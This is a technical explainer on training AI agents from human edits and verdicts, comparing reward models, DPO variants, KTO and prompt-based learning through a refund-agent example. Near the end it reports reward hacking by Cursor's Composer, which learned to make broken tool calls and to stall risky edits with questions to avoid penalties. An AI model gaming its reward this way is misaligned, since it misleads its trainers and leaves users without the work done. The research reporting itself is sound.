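How much an empty edit proves depends on how often reviewers correct the faults in front of them. Let f be the share of outputs that are faulty and a the chance that a reviewer corrects a faulty one. If reviewers never change good outputs, then

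```
P(faulty | not edited) = f · (1 − a) / (1 − f · a)
```

If 20% of refunds are faulty and reviewers correct 30% of those, about 15% of the unedited refunds are faulty. If reviewers correct 80%, the figure falls to about 5%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study the reverse problem. Users may copy an answer they like, but often they don't. Copying also depends on the task, since people copy facts more often than small talk. The researchers therefore trained one model to estimate whether the user liked an answer and another to estimate whether the user would copy it. For each answer that wasn't copied, these estimates give the probability that the user liked it anyway, and the reward model uses that probability instead of counting the answer as disliked.

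The method was tested on three public datasets with simulated user behavior. With the usual approach of counting silence as dislike, a reward model explained 12% of the variation in the true labels on one dataset and 55% on another. With the new method, it explained 31% and 79%. When answers were weighted by how likely users were to respond, but silence still counted as dislike, the model explained only 6% on the first dataset. The new method helped most when users seldom responded.

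Simulated users are easier to model than real ones. A more basic difficulty is that the data show only how often people both liked an answer and acted on it. A low rate could mean that few people liked the answer or that few of those who did copied it, and the method's guarantee holds only if the model separates the two correctly. A refund team can get a direct estimate of a from the planted errors described earlier, which measure how often reviewers correct a fault.

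The corresponding test is a blind check of a random sample of unedited outputs. If 15% of the sample is faulty, the team can give each unchecked output a target of 0.85 instead of 1 when it trains on single labels. Using only outputs that a reviewer has explicitly accepted is better still. The team can make a preference pair from an accepted output and a deliberately damaged copy, such as one with two prices swapped.

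### Ranking the agent's own outputs

When developers use a reward model to train or run an agent, the model usually scores only the agent's outputs. A reward model trained on corrections may never have seen two agent outputs compared. In an extreme case, it could give every human-edited text a score of 5 and every agent text a score of 0. It would then pick the corrected version in almost every pair, but give all the agent's outputs the same score.

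The edit-trained model in the writing benchmark came close to this pattern, with 99.8% accuracy when comparing published authors with AI imitations and 51.0% when comparing two AI outputs. In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, each with the top score of 10. The retrained model gave other paragraphs by such authors a median score of 8.9, and AI-written ones between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers see this as evidence that the model generalizes. But it may also have learned that paragraphs by award-winning authors get a 10, so the gap is weak evidence of how well it would rank two AI texts.

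To test for this problem, the team takes pairs of the agent's own outputs, has people choose between them without knowing which one the reward model scores higher, and measures how often their choices match the model's scores. A model with high accuracy on corrections but 50% accuracy on these pairs is no better than chance at ranking the outputs it is meant to score.

The remedy is to include training pairs in which the agent wrote both halves. The three-way order supplies one for every edited case, which is a good reason to let reviewers choose before they edit. A team with a test environment can produce many more by running the agent repeatedly from the same step. In the earlier example, 11 of 20 reruns from the agent's reasoning still refunded $84.00. If the other nine refunded $31.50, the team could form 99 pairs. Software can label them by checking the amount, although a person should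 compare the messages. Many of these pairs will be nearly identical to one another, so a handful from each case is probably enough.

### Held-out tests on pairs of runs

For an agent, the test should compare whole runs, since a good final message can hide a bad step. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built such a benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, with 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. In each pair, both agents had the same request and tools. The tasks cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of harmful requests, and cases where the tools needed are missing or the available ones are irrelevant.

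About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models, including their natural mistakes. The researchers made the rest by damaging good runs, either with fixed rules or by having a language model make small changes. Some of these changes alter only what the agent tells the user and leave every tool call and result intact. In the refund case, such a change would produce a run that correctly refunds $31.50 but tells the customer to expect $84.00.

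Three language models scored each run, and a further check had to confirm which run in each pair was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 1 is perfect. For most pairs, though, the answer treated as correct is the language models' judgment, which no person has checked.

The researchers tried to prevent judges from identifying the better run by its length. In most categories, the better and worse runs are almost equally long. In error recovery, for example, they average 4,545 and 4,462 tokens. Refusals are an exception, averaging 1,219 tokens for the better runs and 2,233 for the worse ones. A judge that simply chose the shorter run might do well in that category, which has only 51 pairs.

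No model was reliable across the whole benchmark. These are the best average and some of the other results:

| Model | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, a general language model | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, a general language model | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |

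Newer models may well do better, but a team can use the errors to decide what to test. Accuracy fell sharply on the longest inputs, and several models did worse than chance once the input passed 32,000 tokens. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that had completed the original request. Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls, a tendency the researchers call an "effort bias". A refund agent trained with such a judge might learn to look up the same order three times.

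The refund team can build a smaller test on the same principles. It should use recent runs by the current agent, taken from cases that supplied no training pairs, and include overpayments, underpayments and messages that contradict the refund. Reviewers choose the better run in each pair, and the team reports the reward model's accuracy for each kind of error. If the judge reads both runs together, the team should test each pair in both orders, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%, so an improvement of a few points after a change in the training data could easily be chance.

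## Training the AI system itself on corrections

A reward model improves the agent only indirectly, through later reinforcement learning. A team can also train the agent directly on the corrections. Misra and colleagues study this option in theory and in experiments, for assistants whose users edit a draft before using it.

### Three signals from one edit

As mentioned earlier, one edit supplies a target to imitate, a preference pair and a cost, the edit distance. If y⁺ is the edited output and y⁻ the original, the three objectives are:

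```
Imitation:   maximize the average of  log π(y⁺|x)
Preference:  minimize the average DPO loss, with y⁺ chosen and y⁻ rejected
Cost:        minimize the average of  c(x, y) + β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],
             where the agent in training generates y
```

The first method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the third, the team trains a cost model c to predict how much a user would change a given output. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with low predicted cost more likely, while the second term of the objective keeps the agent close to its starting point π₀.

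The cost model learns only from the old agent's outputs, so it may badly underestimate the cost of unusual ones. To guard against this, Misra and colleagues' theory uses the highest prediction among all the cost models that fit the data well. This maximum is impractical to compute in general, and they left the cost-based method out of their experiments.

The analysis doesn't depend on how the team measures the cost of an edit. Edit distance is a crude measure of harm, so a refund team could also count the dollars overpaid.

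### Which signal suits which editors

To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let q(b|x, a) be the probability that a user who sees output a changes it to b, and let π* be the best policy, the one that minimizes the expected cost plus the penalty for leaving π₀. Their "balance equation" is

```
q(b|x, a) / q(a|x, b) = π*(b|x) / π*(a|x)
```

If the best policy is nine times as likely to produce the $31.50 message as the $84.00 one, users are assumed to change $84.00 to $31.50 nine times as often as they make the opposite change. Under this assumption, pairs made from edits follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with lower expected cost in place of higher reward, which justifies using DPO even though the agent wrote only one of the two texts.

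"Best" here means what the editors want. Customers who edited their own refunds would rarely lower one that was too high, so $84.00 could count as a good answer under the theory. The company therefore needs editors who apply its policy.

Misra and colleagues also assume that users turn any output they see into the best one with probability at least γ. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing closes at least a share γ of the gap between the agent's outputs and the best policy's, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). At most 20% of the gap remains after editing if γ is 0.8, but as much as 90% may remain if γ is 0.1.

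Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the system to produce the edited outputs, so the system can inherit any gap the editors left between those outputs and ideal ones. More edits of the original system's outputs won't remove this gap, but editing the retrained system's outputs can reduce it. DAgger similarly keeps collecting advice on the newest policy. If each round of editing and retraining closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap (γ = 0.1), ten rounds would leave at most 35% of the original gap, ignoring errors in training.

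DPO has no such limit, because even a partial edit shows which of two outputs is better. However, it needs pairs that cover the kinds of output the trained agent might produce, and the number of examples required grows as coverage gets worse. The theory gives these conditions for each method:

| Method | Most suitable conditions |
|---|---|
| SFT | Editors usually finish the job, or the agent is already close to the best policy |
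| DPO | Editors often fix only part of an output, and the pairs cover a wide range of outputs |
| Learning from cost | Neither condition holds, but the cost is simple to predict and the original agent sometimes produces the best output |

### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summaries and emails. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. Each kind of source document came with hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", which the agent had to infer. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails.

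In one version of the data, the simulated user applied every preference. In the other, the user picked a few at random and ignored the rest. The final test always used the thorough editor, with 200 new requests and three repetitions. The table shows the mean edit distance divided by the length of the agent's response, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
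|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Live choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT helped a lot when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than SFT on both tasks when the edits were partial.

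The theory does not explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. A cost of 1.08 means the user made more word changes than the response had words. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off every method's outputs after 200 characters of repetition, so the scores for DPO and the combined loss depend partly on this cutoff.

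Combining the losses worked best by far on summaries. On emails, it only matched DPO when the edits were thorough and did no better than an untrained agent when they were partial. Misra and colleagues suspect that they weighted the SFT loss poorly. They had picked the settings that made held-out edits most probable rather than those that left users with the least to edit. When they replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B, the combined loss beat DPO on emails after thorough edits (0.24 against 0.30) but still lost after partial ones (0.40 against 0.30).

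The method in the last row of the table requires no decision in advance. The system keeps all three trained models and chooses one for each request. It favors models that have performed well on average so far, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. Across the four settings, it fell short of the best method by at most about 0.16, the same as the combined loss. The largest shortfall was 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. Because it sometimes tries the weaker models, this approach does worse than a single model that is always best.

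The edits in these experiments were simulated, not made by people, and they were large, with nearly one word change for every word in the untrained model's summaries. A reviewer who changes only a refund amount produces a very different pair, in which the original and the correction are nearly identical.

### How DPO can make the right answer less likely

Lambert warns that DPO's loss can shrink while the chosen output becomes less probable. Suppose the $31.50 output and the $84.00 output both start with a log-probability of −10, and after training the first is at −14 and the second at −20. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (−4 + 10) = 0.6, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44. Training appears to be working, but the right answer, $31.50, is now about 55 times less likely than before.

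Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this "likelihood displacement". Probabilities must add up to 1, so if both outputs in the pair become less likely, others become more likely. That is harmless if the probability shifts to another wording of the right message, but it would be a serious failure if the agent started refunding $52.50.

Displacement is more likely when the two outputs are similar. In `refund(1182, 31.50)` and `refund(1182, 84.00)`, the text before the amount is the same, so its probability cancels out of the DPO loss. DPO then raises the probability of the first amount and lowers that of the second with equal weight. But the two amounts follow the same text and may have similar internal representations, so lowering the second amount's probability can also lower the first's.

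Razin and colleagues showed the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. In OLMo-1B, the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The effect can therefore occur without long outputs or conflicting examples.

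They then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For over 70% of the requests, both outputs in the pair were refusals, one slightly better than the other. After training on these pairs, the models instead refused fewer of the requests in the training set. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

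To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score called CHES. Let h⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors while it processes the chosen output, and h⁻ the same for the rejected one. Then

```
CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²
```

A high score means that the model being trained represents the two outputs similarly. On two ordinary preference datasets, pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed as a warning sign, barely predicted displacement.

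That last result is somewhat encouraging for teams that collect small edits. But few pairs in ordinary preference data are nearly identical, so the test provides little evidence about pairs that differ only in one number. CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO collapse on some of their stepwise edits, and in the FlowPRO robot experiments, DPO alone made even the operators' correct actions less likely.

DPO can also lower its loss without changing what the agent does. Suppose the agent makes the $84.00 call with probability 0.60 and the $31.50 call with probability 0.01. If training divides the first probability by e and multiplies the second by e, they become 0.22 and 0.03. The loss has fallen, but the agent is still about eight times as likely to overpay as to make the $31.50 call. Corrections are prone to this problem because a person wrote the chosen output, and the agent might never have produced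 it.

### Changing the loss

The usual remedies add something to the loss that depends on the chosen output alone. Write r⁺ for β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)], which is positive if the chosen output has become more likely since training began, and r⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected output. DPO's loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). The main alternatives are:

```
DPO with an SFT term:  −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − α · log π(y⁺|x)
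DPO-Positive:          −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺))
APO-zero:              −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)
APO-down:              σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)
```

The next table applies them to two possible results of training. In the first, both outputs become less likely, as in the example above. In the second, the chosen output rises to −9 and the rejected one falls to −15, so the difference between the two outputs is the same as in the first. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

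| Loss | At the start | Both fall | Chosen output rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO with an SFT term (α = 1) | 10.69 | 14.44 | 9.44 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.44 |
| APO-zero | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| APO-down | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

DPO rates the two results equally. The SFT term and DPO-Positive both count the first result as worse than no training.

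The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, as in Misra and colleagues' combined loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusals further, but few review teams have enough corrections to discard 95% of them.

α is hard to choose. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the SFT term easily outweighs the DPO term. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, it initially pushes up the chosen output's probability twenty times as strongly as the DPO term does. The imbalance grows as DPO's push weakens, and the agent may overfit or drift far from its starting point. With a small α, such as 0.01, the loss behaves much like plain DPO.

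With the settings that Misra and colleagues tried, the SFT push would start out two to twenty times as strong as the push away from the original outputs. Yet the cost of summaries was 0.21 with the combined loss and 0.54 with SFT alone, so even a fairly weak push away may be valuable.

**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen output becomes less likely than it was at the start. They set the penalty's weight λ between 5 and 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). Even with the penalty, the loss can fall while the chosen output becomes less likely. For example, if the chosen output falls by 1 and the rejected one by 20, the loss with λ = 5 is 0.22, well below its starting value. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPO-Positive reduces the problem without removing its cause, which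 is that training can always lower the loss by making the rejected output even less likely.

Bounded DPO, a method from Cho and colleagues, limits that reward. In the loss, it replaces the rejected output's current probability with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. An equal mixture can never fall below half the starting probability, however unlikely the output becomes. In the example above, the loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.87 if both outputs became less likely, and drop to 0.61 if the chosen one became more likely. Cho and colleagues report better results with Bounded DPO than with DPO, DPO-Positive or an added SFT term, but they did not design it for corrections.

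(A different method also goes by the abbreviation DPOP, often used for DPO-Positive. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the output that the starting model would produce by always picking its most likely next token. Anyone who copies settings from a paper should check which of the two it means.)

**Anchored objectives** let the developer choose whether training raises or lowers the probability of the chosen output. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues recommend one such objective, APO-zero, when the chosen outputs are better than what the model usually produces (*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, 2024). APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, and each effect weakens as that probability moves away from its starting value. Once the rejected output's probability has fallen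 far, training therefore mostly raises the chosen output's probability. In the table, APO-zero only slightly favors the better result when the changes are small.

APO-down is for models whose outputs are already better than the chosen outputs. It lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected output, but lowers that of the rejected one more. Dhaipule and colleagues' loss for Amazon's old translation edits works on the same principle.

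D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a light revision by GPT-4 Turbo. These are the best gains in percentage points over 18 rounds of training, on two versions of a benchmark of hard questions:

| Loss | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the revisions | 0.65 | 2.70 |
| DPO | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 | 5.95 |
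| APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 |

APO-zero came first on both versions, but its lead over DPO shrank from about seven points to less than one. The researchers also picked the best of 18 rounds by its score on the benchmark itself, which inflates every method's score. APO-down did poorly, as expected, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote better answers than the model being trained.

They also trained the model on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch. On the June version, APO-zero lowered the score by 1.70 points and DPO lowered it by 5.00. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the edited answers and the new ones, so the benefit of the edits seems to come from keeping most of the original text. That supports collecting edits instead of new answers, at least when the reviewer's edit fixes something important.

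Based on validation tests, CH-Wang and colleagues chose APO-down for all their edited pairs, which seems to contradict these results. But they had first run SFT on the fully revised answers, so the model may already have been better than many of the half-revised answers in its training pairs. The right loss can therefore change from one training stage to the next.

### Starting with SFT

An SFT stage before preference training addresses the other problem, corrections that the agent would almost never produce. Berger and colleagues got their best translations this way. SFT can also use outputs that people left unchanged, which preference training can't. In Berger and colleagues' Russian data, editors left 57% of the machine translations unchanged, compared with 6% in German.

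For the preference stage, they replaced DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs grows. IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalizes anything wider:

```
IPO loss = ( log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] − 1/(2β) )²
```

With β at 0.1, the target is 5. Berger and colleagues chose IPO because the edited text always ranks above the original, so nothing in the data limits how far DPO pushes the two apart. But IPO, like DPO, depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with it too. The best version Berger and colleagues tested had an SFT stage beforehand and an SFT term in the loss.

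### Extra weight on the changed words

The losses above treat every word in the corrected output alike. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried giving more weight to the words that people had changed. When their model described images, it often mentioned things that weren't there. Annotators corrected an average of 2.65 passages in each of about 1,400 responses.

Yu and colleagues then ran DPO with a different measure of each response's log-probability:

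```
( sum over unchanged tokens + γ · sum over changed tokens ) / N
N = number of unchanged tokens + γ · number of changed tokens
```

Here γ is a weight, set to 5 (unrelated to Misra and colleagues' γ). If two of the eight tokens in a refund call differ, this change raises their share of the total weight from 25% to 63%.

On 146 test questions, the share of responses with at least one invented detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. With plain DPO on the same corrections, it fell to 57.5%. The extra weight therefore made a difference of about three responses, which could easily be chance. Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on an existing set of questions and answers about images, which had already reduced the rate to 65.1%.

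The corrections themselves seem more valuable than the weighting. Training on 200 of them reduced invented details about as much as training on 2,200 ordinary rankings from another project. The two datasets differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using corrections rather than verdicts. The models are also old.

Weighting doesn't prevent displacement, because the loss still depends on a difference. A refund team that wants the agent to pay attention to the amount could try combining weighting with an SFT term.

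### Changing the prompt instead

A company may not need to train anything. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, left GPT-4 unchanged and used edits to improve its prompt. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. After a user makes more than a trivial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "concise, with bullet points".
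2. The system stores the description with a numerical representation of the request.
3. For a new request, it finds the most similar earlier ones (one or five in the experiments).
4. It merges their descriptions and adds the result to the agent's prompt.

In tests where GPT-4 also played the user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance over 200 requests by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. There was still much room for improvement, since an agent given the user's true preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER on both tasks.

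Two simpler approaches did worse. Adding earlier edits to the prompt reduced editing of summaries by about 20% but did not reduce editing of emails. Inferring one general preference for all requests led to more editing of summaries than no learning, because the user wanted different styles for different documents. A refund team that turned its corrections into one long list of rules could have the same problem.

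The human tests were small. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best simpler method's. Three people also edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave them. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to summaries written with the true preferences.

Users can read and correct an inferred preference, which they can't do with a model's weights. This is useful because one edit can fit several explanations, so the inference may be wrong. Storing preferences is also cheaper than training a separate model for each user. A company with a million users can store a few lines of text for each but is unlikely to train a million models.

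Newer models follow detailed instructions better than GPT-4 did, so this approach may well have become more competitive. The results above don't show whether it has, and Gao and colleagues did not compare CIPHER with fine-tuning.

### A procedure for choosing

No study has compared all these methods on real corrections to an agent's tool calls. The following order starts with the steps that need the fewest resources and includes checks for the failures described above.

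1. **Try the prompt.** If one rule explains many corrections, add it to the agent's instructions and rerun some held-out cases. If preferences differ between users, infer them separately and let users see the result. Move on to training if the same errors keep coming back.
2. **Compare the corrections with the current agent.** In a blind check, have people choose between the corrected outputs and what the agent produces today. If the agent usually wins, don't train it to imitate the corrections. Collect new ones, or try a loss such as APO-down that learns only from the direction of the change.
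3. **Run SFT if the corrections usually win.** Use those that checkers found acceptable, along with outputs that reviewers explicitly accepted. If the reviewers are thorough, this may be enough.
4. **Add preference training if errors remain.** Start from the model after SFT and use the original and corrected outputs as pairs, including corrections that fixed only part of the problem. A combined DPO and SFT loss is a reasonable first choice, with several values of α. DPO-Positive and APO-zero are the obvious alternatives.
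5. **Track the two log-probabilities separately.** Measure them on held-out pairs throughout the preference stage. Unless the team has chosen APO-down, a steady fall for the corrected outputs is a reason to stop, then increase the weight on them or remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores.
6. **Pick the final model by what it does.** Run each candidate on held-out cases in a test environment and count the wrong refunds. Check for repeated text, unusually long messages and new kinds of error, such as refunds that match neither the original nor the correction.
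7. **Introduce it gradually.** If two candidates do well on different cases, send each a small share of live requests and shift more toward the one whose outputs reviewers correct less. Keep reviewing random cases as well, to catch errors that nobody reports.

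## Whether verdicts alone can keep a system improving

Corrections take more work to collect, check and store than verdicts. If verdicts alone could keep the refund agent improving, the company wouldn't need the editing screen or most of the extra fields in its records.

### What verdicts have achieved

A user can give a verdict by pressing a key or moving on, so a popular product collects millions of them. Recent verdicts are also about the current system's own outputs. And people can often judge work they couldn't have written.

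Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has relied heavily on verdicts. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

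This kind of training needs verdicts on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor kept releasing new versions to users. Each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If both figures are relative changes for the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. That is an improvement for people who dislike interruptions, but it could come entirely from learning when to show nothing, without any new ability to write good suggestions.

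By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

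Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. At another point, it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward. A refund agent trained on verdicts could similarly learn to ask for another photo whenever a case looked difficult.

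Companies can also check whether users keep an output after accepting it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot coding assistant had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. Whether users keep a suggestion is a better test than whether they accept it, since people sometimes accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. But the rewritten code is a correction, and a company that records only whether users kept the suggestion loses that correction.

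Verdicts can also train reward models for general use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million. People checked a small share, language models judged many more using the human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. The best reward model trained on the selected pairs has eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

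The researchers then used their reward model to train two language models. These are average scores on four tests of chat ability:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the better of two earlier reward models | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the new reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Both final models scored slightly higher than the official chat versions (40.2 and 51.2). Human checking of new pairs raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points when only language models checked them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point.

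Verdicts also helped more when annotators had more information. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their verdicts raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good response needed, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and other tools as well. A refund reviewer who can see the order and the policy should likewise give more useful verdicts. Liu and colleagues call some of their pairs "corrected", but they only swapped the chosen and rejected labels in these pairs, without anyone writing a better response.

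### Learning from one output at a time

Cursor's users judge one suggestion at a time, so their verdicts don't form preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed Kahneman-Tversky optimization for this kind of data. It's named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for each output depends on its label:

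```
r = log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

good output:  loss = λ⁺ · (1 − σ(β · (r − z)))
bad output:   loss = λ⁻ · (1 − σ(β · (z − r)))
```

As in DPO, r measures how much more likely the output has become since training began. The reference point z measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from where it started. The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ set how much good and bad examples count.

If training makes a $31.50 refund more likely after every request, whether or not anything arrived broken, r rises for the correct refund, but so does z. If both reach 4, the loss for a good output stays at 0.5 (with a weight of 1). If r reaches 4 while z reaches only 1, the loss falls to 0.43 with β at 0.1. A general increase in refunds therefore doesn't lower the loss, so the policy has to learn when the refund is right.

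The slope of the loss shrinks when r is far from z in either direction. This limits the damage from a reviewer who presses the wrong button, but it can also make training ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

The method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their single labels by splitting ordinary preference pairs. With one 7-billion-parameter model, they discarded 90% of the good examples and still beat DPO. These models are old, so the ranking may have changed, but the results show that unpaired verdicts can be enough for preference training.

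When the labels are unbalanced, they recommend choosing weights so that the good examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If reviewers approve 380 refunds and reject 20, each rejection should weigh about 13 to 19 times as much as an approval. A company especially worried about overpayments could give rejections even more weight.

### When no good output turns up

Verdicts select among outputs that the system has already produced. If each output has probability p of being good, the chance that n outputs include at least one good one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

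| Probability of a good output | Chance of one in 8 | Chance of one in 128 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 99.9% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 72% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 12% | 2,995 |

In the top row, reviewers can pick the good output. In the bottom row, they would have to read 1,000 outputs on average to find a good one, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. A reviewer who knows the answer can write it down instead, and SFT can train on it no matter how unlikely the agent was to produce it.

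This difficulty can stop reinforcement learning altogether. One common method has a model attempt each problem several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a four-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a math dataset even with 32 attempts at each.

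The researchers collected problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. Encouraging more varied outputs did not help much, and adding easier problems to the training slowed progress on the hard ones. They then gave the model the opening of a correct solution, often written by a person, and asked it to continue. They used the shortest opening that still let the model succeed occasionally, and trained on each problem both with and without it.

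The model became better at solving the hard problems without help. On competition mathematics, it scored up to 58% on a single attempt, compared with 48% before training. Training it to imitate the full human solutions worked less well, because it either memorized them or lost its own way of reasoning. So a refund reviewer might sometimes do better to supply only the missing thought, "the policy covers only the damaged item", and let the agent write the call and the message.

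The sampling argument has limits, because a system's outputs change as it trains. If reviewers reward messages that at least mention the policy, the agent will write more of them, and good messages that were once rare may become common. Verdicts can also work by elimination when there are few options. An agent that learns not to refund $84.00, $52.50 or $0 has little left to try except $31.50. The argument is strongest for tasks with many possible outputs and no credit for partial success, like the math problems in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

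### Other sources of good outputs

The agent can sometimes produce the missing output without a reviewer's help. If software can recognize a correct refund, the company can run the agent 3,000 times in a test environment and keep the runs that pass. This is often cheaper than asking a person, but it doesn't work if the agent never succeeds or if software can't judge the result, as with the tone of a message.

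A stronger model can also supply good outputs, as Claude did in the takeover experiments by Lauffer and colleagues. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) showed that a fairly small set of correct solutions from other sources can make hard problems trainable, even when the model's own attempts almost never succeed. However, this works only if the stronger model can produce the right answer, so it won't help when only a company's employees know its refund policy.

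Some systems need outside examples mainly at the start. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a training loop that began with synthetic and human-annotated data and later reused the agent's own trajectories.

Cursor has tried another approach, in which a model corrects itself after a hint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), a single reward for a long run is a noisy signal of where the run went wrong. So the developers insert a short hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools after the agent has called one that doesn't exist. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it, at that step only.

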